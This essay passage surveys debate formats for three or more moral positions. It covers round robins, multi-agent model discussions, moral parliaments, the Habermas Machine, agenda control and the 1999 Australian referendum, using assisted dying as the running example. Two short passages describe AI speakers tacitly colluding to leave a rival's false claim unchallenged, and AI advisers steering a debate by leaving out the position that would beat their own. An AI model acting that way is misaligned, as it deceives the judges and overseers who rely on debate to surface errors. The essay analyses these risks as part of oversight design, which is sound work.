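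None of these results shows whether debate led the judge to better moral answers. In the 2026 experiment, accuracy meant the share of judges who chose the true statement. The questions in the 2025 experiment had no agreed answers, so Carro and colleagues could measure who persuaded the judge but not whether the judge was right to be persuaded. A researcher could use majority opinion as the answer key, but the score would measure conformity. By that standard, an English judge in 1785 who agreed with Bentham's essay would have got the answer wrong.

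## Debate formats for three or more positions

As before, position A allows assisted dying for no one, B for terminally ill adults, and C for any competent adult with unbearable suffering. An organiser can include all three. The simplest way is to hold several debates with two speakers each. The organiser can also put three speakers in one debate, or use a procedure for finding a compromise instead of a winner.

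### A round robin of two-sided debates

In a round robin, every position debates every other position. Three positions need three debates: A against B, A against C and B against C. The judge votes after each debate, and the organiser compares the results at the end. Each debate still has only two speakers, so each speaker gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

The main drawback of debating every pair of positions is the number of debates. Each of the k positions has k − 1 opponents, but k(k − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are k(k − 1)/2 debates. The total doubles if the organiser repeats each debate with the speaking order swapped.

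| Positions | Pairs | Debates with both speaking orders | Words to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 7,200 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 12,000 |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 43,200 |

The times in the last column are based on three 100-word statements per side, the limit in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment. At that length, a judge could read six debates in about 15 minutes and twenty in under an hour. Reading the debates among nine positions, the number needed to cover both who qualifies for assisted dying and how they die, would take about three hours. These estimates are low because serious moral arguments usually need more than 300 words a side.

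To avoid holding every debate twice to offset the effect of speaking order, Irving and colleagues suggested letting both debaters write at the same time, although they warned that this might make the game noisier or harder for AI systems to learn. They also considered borrowing komi from Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points to compensate for moving second. Komi is simplest to apply if judges give scores. Irving and colleagues thought it could also work when judges only name a winner, provided that chance affects the verdicts enough compared with the advantage of going first.

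An organiser who only wants to find the pairwise winner doesn't need to hold every debate. The winner of the first debate faces the next position, and so on through the list. The winner of the last of these debates then faces any position it has not yet met. If it wins all of these remaining debates, it is the pairwise winner, and if it loses one, there is no pairwise winner. For k positions, this takes at most 2k − 3 debates, so five positions need at most seven debates instead of ten. However, a position that loses early may get only one hearing.

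Dividing the debates among several panels saves each judge time but makes the results harder to interpret. If one panel prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, the cycle may exist only because the panels had different members.

A round robin can also give odd results when the list contains near-duplicates. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each position has one win. The organiser then adds a second version of C that differs only in its paperwork. Both versions beat A, lose to B and draw with each other. If a draw counts as half a win, B now comes first with two wins because it beats both versions of C, while each version of C has one and a half and A has one.

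Another weakness of a round robin is that no single debate compares all three positions. Supporters of B may say that it avoids both the cruelty of A and the risks of C, but the judge hears half of that case in one debate and half in a later one. Judges also remember earlier debates, so different judges should hear the debates in different orders.

### One debate with a speaker for each position

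The obvious way to compare all the positions is to put every speaker in the same debate. Each speaker makes an opening statement, the speakers take turns replying to one another, and the judge then decides. If each speaker makes three 100-word statements, three speakers produce 900 words and five produce 1,500, far fewer than in a round robin.

Word limits keep a five-way debate short partly by leaving objections unanswered. Each speaker has four rivals, so there are twenty possible attacks, and each deserves a reply. A speaker with 200 words left after the opening statement cannot make four attacks and answer four others. A judge who treats silence as a concession will penalise whichever position attracts the most criticism, which is often the one in the middle.

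A third speaker can also weaken the incentive to expose errors. Suppose A's speaker makes a false claim about Oregon, and exposing it would take one turn and cut A's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. In a debate between A and B, B gains all 20 points. If C joins and the benefit is shared equally, B gains only 10. If B could instead gain 12 points by using the turn to strengthen its own case, it will expose the error in the two-sided debate but ignore it in the three-sided one. C has the same choice and may ignore the error too, in which case the judge never learns that the claim was false.

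Speakers can also form alliances. B's speaker might overstate how accurately doctors can predict that a patient has six months to live. In a debate between B and C, C would attack this claim, because B's law depends on a prognosis and C's does not. If A is also in the debate, C might leave the claim unchallenged, because a judge who loses faith in B could decide that no assisted dying law is safe and vote for A, whom C may see as the bigger threat. B could likewise hold back from criticising C. The two speakers don't have to agree on this in advance, and two copies of the same model might predict each other's behaviour particularly easily.

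More speakers also mean more potential critics. Two opponents are more likely than one to catch an error that is easy to point out. Whether this outweighs the effect of alliances and free-riding probably depends on how much each speaker can say, since those matter most when turns are scarce.

An organiser can restore much of the incentive by having the judge score each pair of speakers separately and rewarding speakers for their results against each rival rather than for coming first. If B exposed A's error, B would then get the full benefit in its contest with A, however much C gained. The organiser can also add a critic with no position to defend, like the one Elasky and colleagues tested, whose only job is to find errors.

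Irving and colleagues proposed a version of debate that has many agents and also uses paired scores, but it still has only two sides. A new Alice and a new Bob take over at each step, and the judge sees all the statements and decides which agent won each pair. The seventh Alice therefore has no reason to defend a lie or an honest mistake by the second Alice, whereas a single debater would have reason to defend its own.

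Irving and colleagues had reservations about this proposal. The judge would have to evaluate statements in the middle of an argument, which may be much harder than deciding who won overall, just as an amateur can usually tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. Training is also harder with more than two players. The many-agent version can reproduce any two-player debate by giving all the Alices the same score, but they knew of no natural way to reproduce the many-agent version with two players.

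For three positions, a round robin is usually better if the judge relies on the speakers to catch errors, because six short debates are practical to run. A joint debate is more useful when the facts are not in dispute and the judge mainly needs to compare the positions. The organiser could also hold the paired debates first and finish with one joint session.

### Discussions among two and three AI models

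Most research on groups of AI models does not use the kind of judge that AI debate needs. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that most systems decide by majority vote, a judge or consensus, and that almost all stop after a fixed number of rounds. Consensus is a reasonable aim for a problem with a known answer, but on a moral question it may only show that the models gave way to one another.

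Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose the posts that had divided commenters most. Each model could return one of five verdicts: the writer was at fault, someone else was, everyone was, no one was, or there was too little information. The researchers did not assign positions. They gave the models up to four rounds to agree and told them not to change a verdict merely for the sake of consensus.

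When two models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of dilemmas and never agreed on 9% to 17%. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had all three models take turns in a single discussion, a format they call "round-robin" although the models did not debate in pairs. The models reached consensus on almost every dilemma this way, and when Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of the discussions ended within one round.

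Much of this agreement came from models following earlier speakers. When GPT-4.1 answered at the same time as its partner, it changed its first verdict on at most 3.1% of dilemmas. When the models took turns, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by about nine. Order also affected which verdict won. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, over 70% of dilemmas ended with the writer cleared of blame, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The three-model discussions always used turns, and pairs that took turns also agreed much more often than pairs that answered together, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the consensus came from adding a third model.

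Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that newer models changed their answers much less. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some groups had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some had three different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each model first chose an answer independently, then replied to the others' arguments and recorded its current answer with each reply.

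Across the six combinations of group size and type, models ended with the answer they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Models changed their answers no more often in three-member discussions than in two-member ones, although the discussions were longer and each model debated two others instead of one. Their stated agreement with one another did change with the instructions. When Qian told them to look for common ground, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous argument, compared with 10% to 19% when he told them to test each position hard.

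Forced disagreement made little difference to the answers. In another test with pairs of models, Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose the other's main conclusion. The second model changed its answer 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% when the discussion ran naturally. However, models often switched when they strongly agreed with an objection. In Qian's example, a model switched after another model pointed out that it had overlooked how people ordinarily read the survey question.

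The two studies are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Qian's models committed to an answer before seeing anyone else's, whereas Sachdeva and van Nuenen's later speakers had already read a verdict when they gave their first. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because Claude and Gemini revised 28% to 41% of their verdicts even when all the models answered at the same time. The choice of dilemmas and the age of the models may account for the rest. Whatever the explanation, an organiser who wants three models to contribute three views should collect their answers separately before any discussion.

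A third copy of a model is also unlikely to bring a new perspective. Qian suggests giving the copies different information or tools. In a debate on assisted dying, one could work from Oregon's records, another from Dutch case reports and a third from the testimony of disabled people. The judge would then hear evidence that a single model might not have looked for.

Some researchers now treat disagreement as a finding to report rather than a fault to remove. *KITA AI* (2026) describes a system for policy questions that gives each agent a demographic identity and an explicit ethical framework, and reports failure to agree as a result. The paper also discusses an earlier system, ADEPT, in which agents debate a medical triage case as ethicists and the output describes the range of their views. Such reports help identify where positions differ, but they don't give a judge a verdict.

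### Briefing people before a moral discussion

None of these experiments tested how people respond to more than two sides. *Get Complicated* (2020), a study by the psychologists Katharina Kugler and Peter Coleman, looks as if it might have. They recruited 88 students at a German university and formed 44 pairs who disagreed about euthanasia, abortion or the punishment of sexual offenders. Each pair talked for about 20 minutes and tried to write a statement that both could accept.

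Just before the discussion, both members of each pair read a background text. Half the pairs read a text that related the opposing opinions to each other to encourage complex thinking. On euthanasia, it asked whether a fatal illness with great pain violates human dignity, and whether other people violate it by deciding about someone's life or death. The other pairs read a text that set the opinions against each other, with the reader's own side as the main case and the opposing view as a counterargument. A supporter of euthanasia therefore read that such an illness does violate dignity.

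All 22 pairs who read the complex text wrote a joint statement, compared with 10 of the 22 pairs who read the simpler one. On a five-point scale for quality of political reasoning, the statements averaged 3.59 for the complex text and 2.10 for the simpler one. The researchers also scored what participants wrote on their own afterwards, from 1 for seeing only one legitimate view to 7 for fully integrating several. Those scores averaged 4.20 and 2.47 respectively, a difference of about two standard deviations. In the discussion, people who had read the complex text asked more questions relative to stating their own views (d = 1.66, where d is the difference in standard deviations), and their feelings were somewhat more positive (d = 0.62).

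Kugler and Coleman compared two texts that had the same basic content and covered the same opposing opinions, but related those opinions differently. Every discussion had two people. The study therefore did not compare two-sided with many-sided presentation, and its results do not show that adding a third speaker to an AI debate would make anyone think in a more complex way.

Readers of the complex text were also told that it was important to consider different perspectives, and readers of the simpler text that it was important to have a clear perspective. Kugler and Coleman acknowledge that participants may have responded to what they thought the researchers expected. The outcome was agreement between two people, who could both be wrong, rather than a better judgement by a third.

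Still, the study suggests an easy way to improve a debate between A and C. Before the debate starts, the judge could read a short text explaining what the two positions share, where they differ and why some people hold B. An organiser could test this by giving one group of judges such a text and another group a plain list of arguments for A and C, then asking both groups to describe B and the main reasons for it.

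### A moral parliament

The moral parliament starts from a different problem, which is how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described it informally, as a metaphor that he and his colleague Toby Ord did not think was exactly correct. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, later set it out more fully:

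1. The person gives each moral theory a credence, meaning a degree of confidence that it is true.
2. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. A theory with 40% gets 40 of 100 seats.
3. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, suggest new options or agree to back a compromise.
4. The delegates vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this "proportional chances voting" and tentatively prefer it to other rules.

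In their example, Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She divides her confidence among four moral views.

| Moral view | Seats | Permissible meals |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of people and animals such as pigs matters, but clams' is negligible | 30 | Clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters, including clams | 10 | Curry |
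| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Clams or curry |

What Kira should eat depends on which familiar rule she uses. If she follows the theory she finds most credible, she should eat the pork pie. If she chooses the meal most likely to be permissible, she should eat the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. If she weighs how much is at stake on each theory, she should probably eat the curry, because the pleasure she would lose is small compared with the suffering that matters on two of the other views.

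If Kira's delegates voted without negotiating, the pork pie would have a 40% chance of winning, even though 60 of the 100 delegates think it impermissible. Those 60 have a strong reason to negotiate. The 40 who count only human welfare would lose little by switching to clams, so they might agree in return for support on something they care about more. Bargaining can therefore take account of how much a choice matters under each theory without a common scale for measuring it.

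An organiser could adapt this to AI debate by having AI agents play the delegates. Each agent would represent a moral theory, not a practical position, so two agents with different theories might both vote for B. A theory that the decision-maker considers barely credible would get a few seats instead of an equal turn, which avoids one source of false balance.

Proportional seats also prevent near-duplicate theories from distorting the result. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% confident in egoism, the view that people should serve only their own interests. Egoism is the most credible single theory, at 10% compared with 9% for each version of utilitarianism. Utilitarians would have ten of the eleven speakers in a debate with one speaker per theory, but in the parliament they have 90 of the 100 seats, however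 many versions are listed.

A moral parliament requires someone to supply a credence for each theory. A person deciding alone can use her own, but a panel has to combine its members' credences, which may be far apart. People also have to decide how credible each theory is before the discussion, even though that is part of what they might hope to learn from a debate. The method is therefore better suited to choosing how to act under moral uncertainty than to reducing that uncertainty.

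The rules for bargaining are also incomplete. Newberry and Ord describe a family of possible procedures, and the choice among them can change the result. In a debate on assisted dying alone, delegates have no other motions on which to trade votes, so they have to find a compromise within the question. Unless the rules forbid it, a delegate might also gain by threatening to support an option that everyone hates.

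Proportional chances voting protects minorities, but it can select an option that nearly everyone rejects. In the example with ten kinds of utilitarianism, egoists who refuse to bargain would win one vote in ten. Bostrom suggested avoiding this by having the delegates negotiate as if the result were random, while the option with the most votes always wins. This works for imaginary delegates, but an organiser using AI agents would have to mislead them about the voting rule, and a capable model might infer the real one.

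### The Habermas Machine

A group can also look for a statement that its members will accept, without speakers or delegates. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does this with language models. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A typical session worked like this:

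1. About five people each privately write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. One AI model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select statements for the group.
4. The group members rank these statements themselves, then write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the members vote again.
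6. The members choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

This took about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule satisfies independence of clones, which means that very similar drafts cannot split the vote. It would also prevent the problem with two versions of C in the round robin.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the other five. They trained these mediators and offered a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more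 likely to include the minority's view.

The criticism stage also helped. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another 50 groups in which some of the new statements ignored the criticisms. Members ranked those statements below the ones that used their criticisms.

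Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after only reading one another's opinions. This is impressive if the group has to act together, but it is weaker evidence that anyone's moral view improved, since five people can come to agree on a mistake. The machine is designed to produce statements that people endorse, and no opponent has an incentive to show that those statements are wrong.

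The results for minorities are mixed. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper about the machine's limits, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. But the design doesn't guarantee this. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, and calls for a rule that protects minorities in every possible deliberation.

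A minority view can also disappear before the vote, because no voting rule can select a view that none of the drafts express. The 2024 version had no special mechanism for producing diverse drafts and only avoided exact repeats.

The typical failure is a statement that everyone accepts because it avoids the question. Supporters of A, B and C might all agree that dying people deserve better palliative care and that nobody should feel pressure to die. Both points are worth making, but they leave open who should qualify for assisted dying. In the 2024 experiment, the machine wrote informative statements for small groups, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland text.

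They suggest scaling up in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine finding common ground first at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. People could check the statements at every stage. But the seating plan could determine whether a minority is heard. A view held by a tenth of the residents might have one supporter at each table and be dropped in the first round, whereas the same 100 people seated together would fill ten tables and carry ten statements forward.

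Others question the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people work out their own reasons together. According to Volpe, Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

An organiser who wants to preserve disagreement can ask for several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) discusses Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements and software groups those who vote alike. The paper also describes methods for choosing a set of statements that represents a group's opinions in proportion to their support. If the set is large enough, A, B and C could each have a statement. These methods are closer to listing positions than to debating them, because nobody has to answer an objection.

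AI mediation and debate can also work together. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that AI critics or debaters could help people check a mediator's statement for problems, such as opinions that no participant expressed. An organiser could also use a mediator before the debate to help supporters of each position agree on a statement of what they believe. The AI speaker for that position would then have to defend their statement instead of its own version of their view.

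## Who chooses the positions and how the choice can steer the outcome

In the assisted dying example, position A would allow help to die for no one, B for terminally ill adults, and C for any competent adult with unbearable suffering. Suppose that 100 deliberators will decide by majority vote and that they rank the positions like this:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
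| 35 | A | B | C |
| 12 | B | A | C |
| 13 | B | C | A |
| 40 | C | B | A |

B beats A by 65 votes to 35 and beats C by 60 to 40, so B is the pairwise winner. But if the organiser stages only one debate, between A and C, the 25 people who prefer B have to vote for their second choice. Twelve vote for A and thirteen for C, so C wins by 53 to 47, although most of the panel prefers B to C and nobody has argued for B.

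An organiser who wants C to win therefore only needs to pick that pair, even if the debate is fair, with equal turns, equally good debaters and an honest count. Political scientists call this power agenda control, meaning control over which options people vote on and in what order.

A long list of positions does not guarantee that the organiser has been fair. A loses to both of its rivals, so an organiser who wants A to win cannot get that result by choosing a pair, but adding a position might work. If everyone votes once for a favourite, C gets 40 votes, A gets 35 and B gets 25. If the organiser adds a second version of C with slightly different paperwork and C's supporters divide evenly, each version gets 20 votes and A wins with 35.

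The example assumes that the debate changes no one's ranking. If it did, the result between A and C would be harder to predict, since A would win if four people switched from C. But no one could vote for B, however well the debaters argued, because B is not an option. The example also assumes that the organiser knows the rankings. Few organisers would, although one with access to a system like the Habermas Machine, which predicts how people will rank statements, could make a good guess.

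Most steering is probably accidental. An organiser who has never seen a poll might choose A and C because they make the sharpest contrast, and C would still win.

### Adding options to the trolley problem

The choice of positions can affect how people's rankings turn into a result, and research on the trolley problem suggests that it can also affect what people think.

In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger argued that people condemn pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley because they have only two options. In one of his cases, a trolley is about to kill six people, and you can stop it by remotely starting the roller skates of a heavy man, who will roll into its path and die. In a longer version, you can also divert the trolley towards three trapped people, or make it collide with a second trolley that has two people on board. Unger predicted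 that people who would refuse to sacrifice the skater in the short version would sacrifice him in the longer one, because the extra options would get them to think about how to reduce the harm.

Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested this prediction on lay people and moral philosophers. Participants counted as experts if they had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy and worked in, or were competent in, moral philosophy. One version of the case had two options, pushing the man or doing nothing, and the other added four intermediate options. Overall, the extra options raised people's ratings of pushing, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the lay people. Horvath (2022), in a later review, *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, adds that which version participants saw first had a highly significant effect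 on the philosophers but no significant effect on the lay people. This does not prove that philosophers are easier to sway, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the groups hardly differ.

An earlier set of experiments gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *When killing the heavy man seems right*, Wiegmann and Meyer (2015) began with Unger's own wording. They excluded anyone who picked an intermediate option. Among people who chose either the skater or doing nothing, 83% chose the skater in the short version and 91% in the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure had little room to rise because so many people accepted the sacrifice in the short version.

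Wiegmann and Meyer then used a scenario in which a train was heading for nine railway workers and a heavy man was on a bridge. The intermediate options ranged from a trapdoor that would kill two workers to a switch that would kill five. On the same measure, pushing rose from 56% with two options to 75% with six.

The 75% is easy to misread because it leaves out people who chose an intermediate option. Among everyone who saw six options, 52% chose to push, slightly fewer than with two. The larger change was in the share who did nothing, which fell from 44% to 17%, while 30% chose an intermediate option. The whole result could come from people who would throw a switch but never push a man. They would do nothing when given two options and throw a switch when given six, without having changed their minds.

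The third experiment is harder to explain away. Participants saw both versions, in one order or the other, and the short version asked whether to push the man. Only 29% of those who saw it first said yes, compared with 74% of those who had already seen the version with six options. Both groups answered the same question, so the difference must come from what they had read beforehand. Seeing the short version first also changed answers to the long one. On the measure that ignores intermediate options, 83% preferred pushing when the long version came first, but only 56% did when it came second.

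Weijers (2015), in *To Push or Not to Push*, avoided the counting problem by asking 468 students the same question, whether pushing was morally permissible, after describing two, three or five options. With two options, 41.8% said pushing was permissible. With five, a majority said so, and it was larger than the majority that had condemned pushing with two. Other researchers had found only 11% to 18% approval with two options, and Weijers could not explain why his figure was so much higher. That difference doesn't affect the comparison between his own groups, because he assigned students to them at random.

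### Whether the added options are irrelevant

Horvath considers the effect an error. Pushing and doing nothing are available in both versions, with the same consequences, so the presence of other options should not change how they compare. This follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle in the theory of rational choice under which someone who prefers A to C should still prefer A to C when B is added, even if she chooses B.

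An extra option can sometimes matter to a moral judgement. Diverting a trolley from five people towards one may be acceptable, but it is plainly wrong if you could have sent the trolley down an empty track, because a better option was available. It is much harder to see how the options added in the trolley experiments could justify a different judgement, since they all kill more people than pushing does, and adding a worse option doesn't usually make an act permissible.

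Unger would say that the longer list helps people think and that their answers to the short version are mistaken. Wiegmann and Meyer offer several explanations, only some of which support that view. Comparing six options takes effort, which may encourage more deliberate reasoning. The number of deaths may also stand out simply because it is the easiest thing to compare. Or people may see five ways to intervene and one way not to, assume that the right answer is probably an intervention, and pick the one with the fewest deaths.

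The last explanation should worry debate organisers because it resembles Terzian's account of how radio audiences interpret a programme's format. If a list contains A and five schemes for allowing assisted dying, a judge might infer, before hearing any arguments, that the law should allow it in some form.

Wiegmann and Meyer point out that utilitarians will trust the answers to the long version and their opponents will trust the answers to the short one. I don't see how to settle this without taking a side in the moral dispute. An organiser therefore has no neutral list to start from, and should not assume that a two-sided debate shows what people "really" think and that one with more positions distorts it.

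An option can also be included to make a similar one look better. A reader commenting on Weijers's results noticed that one of the five options was to push a man who is holding another man, which kills two people. This is worse in every respect than pushing one man, so it may have made pushing one look better by comparison. Marketers call such an option a decoy. Weijers agreed that a decoy might explain the difference between his three-option and five-option versions, though that difference was not statistically significant. The decoy does not explain the difference between the two-option and three-option versions, because the three-option version did not include it.

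In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) studied decoys with the number of options fixed at three. They started from a classic gambling experiment. In one problem, the first bet offers a 40% chance of $25 and the second a 30% chance of $33. A third bet, with a 40% chance of $22, is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than the second, and its presence draws people to the first. If the third bet is instead clearly worse than the second, some of the same people switch to the second. When Hao and Lewis turned the bets into rescue plans after a natural disaster, they found almost the same pattern. The effect varied in strength across other ethical scenarios, including some without numbers.

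In the assisted dying debate, a decoy might be a version of C with no second medical opinion, which would make C look careful by comparison. But an organiser could not rely on this effect. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023) notes recent doubts about how widely it holds. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found it in moral philosophers only by a lenient statistical test. The most encouraging finding for debate comes from Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019), who report in *Fast then Slow* that the effect disappears when people have time and incentives to revise their choices. An added option can also take support from the one it resembles. Weijers gives the example of a restaurant that adds salad to a choice of fries or a baked potato. The salad attracts health-conscious customers who would have ordered the potato, so fries become more popular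 relative to the potato.

### The Australian republic referendum of 1999

In the 1990s Australians held three main positions on their head of state: keep the Queen, have parliament appoint a president, or have the people elect one. The referendum on 6 November 1999 offered only the first two, and voters rejected the appointed president by 54.9% to 45.1%. Polls had shown for years that more Australians wanted a republic than wanted the monarchy.

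Several people and groups helped choose the alternatives. John Howard, a monarchist, promised before becoming prime minister that a convention would consider the question. Voters elected half of its 152 delegates by postal ballot, and governments appointed the rest. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *1999 Referendum Report and Statistics*, the delegates considered direct election, election by parliament and appointment by a special council. The direct-election models lost in the early rounds. Higley and McAllister (2002), in *Elite division and voter confusion*, attribute this to their supporters' small numbers, poor organisation and internal disagreements. The model of a president appointed by parliament won the final vote 73 to 57, with 22 abstentions, so less than half the convention voted for it.

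Howard's government also controlled the wording. Its first draft asked about a president appointed by two thirds of parliament, without mentioning that the president would replace the Queen. Republicans objected that this would make people think of an American-style president chosen by politicians. Howard's cabinet was divided and he had no majority in the Senate, so he had to mention the Queen in the question.

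Just after the vote, researchers asked voters for their first choice among the three positions. Higley and McAllister give these percentages:

| First choice | All | Voted Yes | Voted No |
|---|---|---|---|
| President elected by the people | 55 | 60 | 49 |
| President appointed by parliament | 21 | 39 | 3 |
| Keep the Queen | 24 | 1 | 48 |

So about half of the No voters wanted a republic. The survey recorded only first choices, but direct election was the first choice of a majority. On these figures, it would have beaten each alternative in a head-to-head vote, yet it was not on the ballot. The survey had slightly too many Yes voters, but adjusting for the actual result only lowers support for direct election to about 54%.

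This looks like the debate between A and C, except that nobody spoke for B in that debate, while Australians heard a great deal about direct election. Two prominent supporters of direct election sat on the official No committee, and the No campaign told "real democrats" to reject a politicians' republic. But the only way supporters could vote for direct election was to vote for the monarchy and hope for another referendum.

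People still disagree about what the result shows. Independent Australia's *Republic News* argues that conservative voters rejected the "wrong" republic and that a reasonable direct-election plan would win. The monarchist page Crowned Republic's *The 1999 Referendum* replies, in effect, that Howard kept his promise by offering voters the model most republican delegates preferred. Both accounts can be right about the facts. Independent Australia's *The road to the 1999 referendum* objects to an earlier stage, arguing that the convention's make-up meant it was always likely to recommend a model like the one it did.

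Higley and McAllister conclude that politicians opposed to change manipulated the result, but their analysis suggests that the choice of model only partly explains it. Across the electorate, the best predictor of how people voted was how they felt about the link with Britain. It was a poor predictor only for the 22% of voters who wanted a republic but voted No. Those voters tended to know less about the constitution and to trust the government less.

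A campaign might also have wiped out a 54% majority. Support for a republic had fallen steadily through most of 1999 as the two sides argued, and monarchists would have attacked direct election too. Some supporters of an appointed president might have joined them, because they feared an elected one would compete with the prime minister.

A deliberative poll held two weeks before the referendum further weakens the case for direct election. A random sample of about 350 Australians spent a weekend in Canberra reading briefing papers, talking in small groups and questioning experts. At the start, about half named direct election as their first choice. By the end only about a fifth did, and most preferred a president appointed by parliament. So each of the three positions came first under some procedure: direct election in the survey, the appointed president in the deliberative poll, and the Queen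 in the referendum.

The assumption of fixed rankings also failed badly during the weekend in Canberra, where an organiser who had polled those 350 people beforehand would have predicted the wrong winner.

### Choosing the question

Someone chooses the question before anyone chooses the positions. In December 2025 the American television network CBS announced a series of debates called "Things That Matter", with questions such as "Has feminism failed women?" and "Does America need God?". In *Why Debate?*, an essay for the Prindle Institute, Boyd (2026) argues that choosing which issues to debate is a political act. Viewers can take a national broadcast as a sign that an issue is important, and Boyd doubts that the issues CBS chose are the most pressing ones. The wording of the first question also puts the claim that feminism has failed women on an equal footing with its denial.

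Millions of Americans disagree about feminism, so CBS's question reflected a real dispute. But the same people also disagree about childcare, abortion and equal pay, and a debate on any of those would have presented feminism differently. The question also offers no obvious side to someone who thinks that feminism helped professional women much more than it helped cleaners.

Organisers of AI debates have the same freedom. They could introduce a debate on the same bill by asking "Should the state make dying people suffer?" or "Should doctors be allowed to kill their patients?" Each wording puts one side on the defensive from the start. "Who, if anyone, should be able to get help to die?" is a better question, partly because it doesn't limit the answers to two.

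Boyd's claim holds for any organiser, however well-meaning, so looking for a neutral person to choose the positions is probably a waste of time. It is more useful to ask what each possible chooser knows, what they stand to gain, and who could overrule them.

### Who could choose

| Who chooses | Reason to trust them | How they might steer |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of a dataset | They rarely care which side wins | They favour questions with two tidy answers |
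| The developer of the AI system | It knows how its models behave | It avoids positions that would embarrass it |
| The AI advisers | They can search a huge literature quickly | They can leave out the position that would beat their own |
| Officials | Voters and courts can hold them to account | They protect the policy they already have |
| A citizens' panel | Its members have no career riding on the result | They depend on whoever briefs them |
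| Anyone, by open nomination | Outsiders can add what insiders missed | Organised groups can flood the list |

People who write datasets may have more influence than they realise. When a researcher writes a dilemma with only two possible actions and later experimenters reuse it, thousands of debates leave out the same alternatives. In Carro and colleagues' dilemma about a student caught cheating, for example, neither side could propose a resit. The researcher who wrote it probably did not intend to steer anyone. A developer who builds two speakers into a product limits the options in a similar way on a larger scale, because every user's question then has to fit the format.

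Letting the AI advisers choose the positions is the most worrying option. A system that favors C can propose A and C as the positions, argue honestly and win, and its opponent would have no false statement to expose. Models can still help draw up a long list, as long as people compare it with other sources and someone else decides which positions get a speaker.

Officials have legitimate authority over public decisions, and it would be odd for a health ministry to let strangers set the terms of its consultation. But Howard opposed the change and his government still drafted the question, which shows the danger of letting an official with a stake in the outcome choose the positions. Such an official could approve the budget and timetable but leave the list of positions to someone else.

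Open nomination is a good way to find positions but a poor way to choose among them. A campaign with 10,000 members can nominate the same idea in fifty wordings, while a hospice nurse with an original proposal may not know the process exists. A citizens' panel is better at choosing, but it is expensive and takes weeks. For a public decision on assisted dying, it would be sensible to let anyone nominate positions, have a panel drawn by lot choose among them, and have officials publish the result. A company testing a model on hundreds of questions cannot do this for each one, but it could at least ask two people who disagree about the subject to approve each list.

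### How citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls do it

Citizens' assemblies have had to solve a similar problem, although most let politicians set the question. The French convention on the end of life drew up its own positions, but only in response to the question the prime minister had asked.

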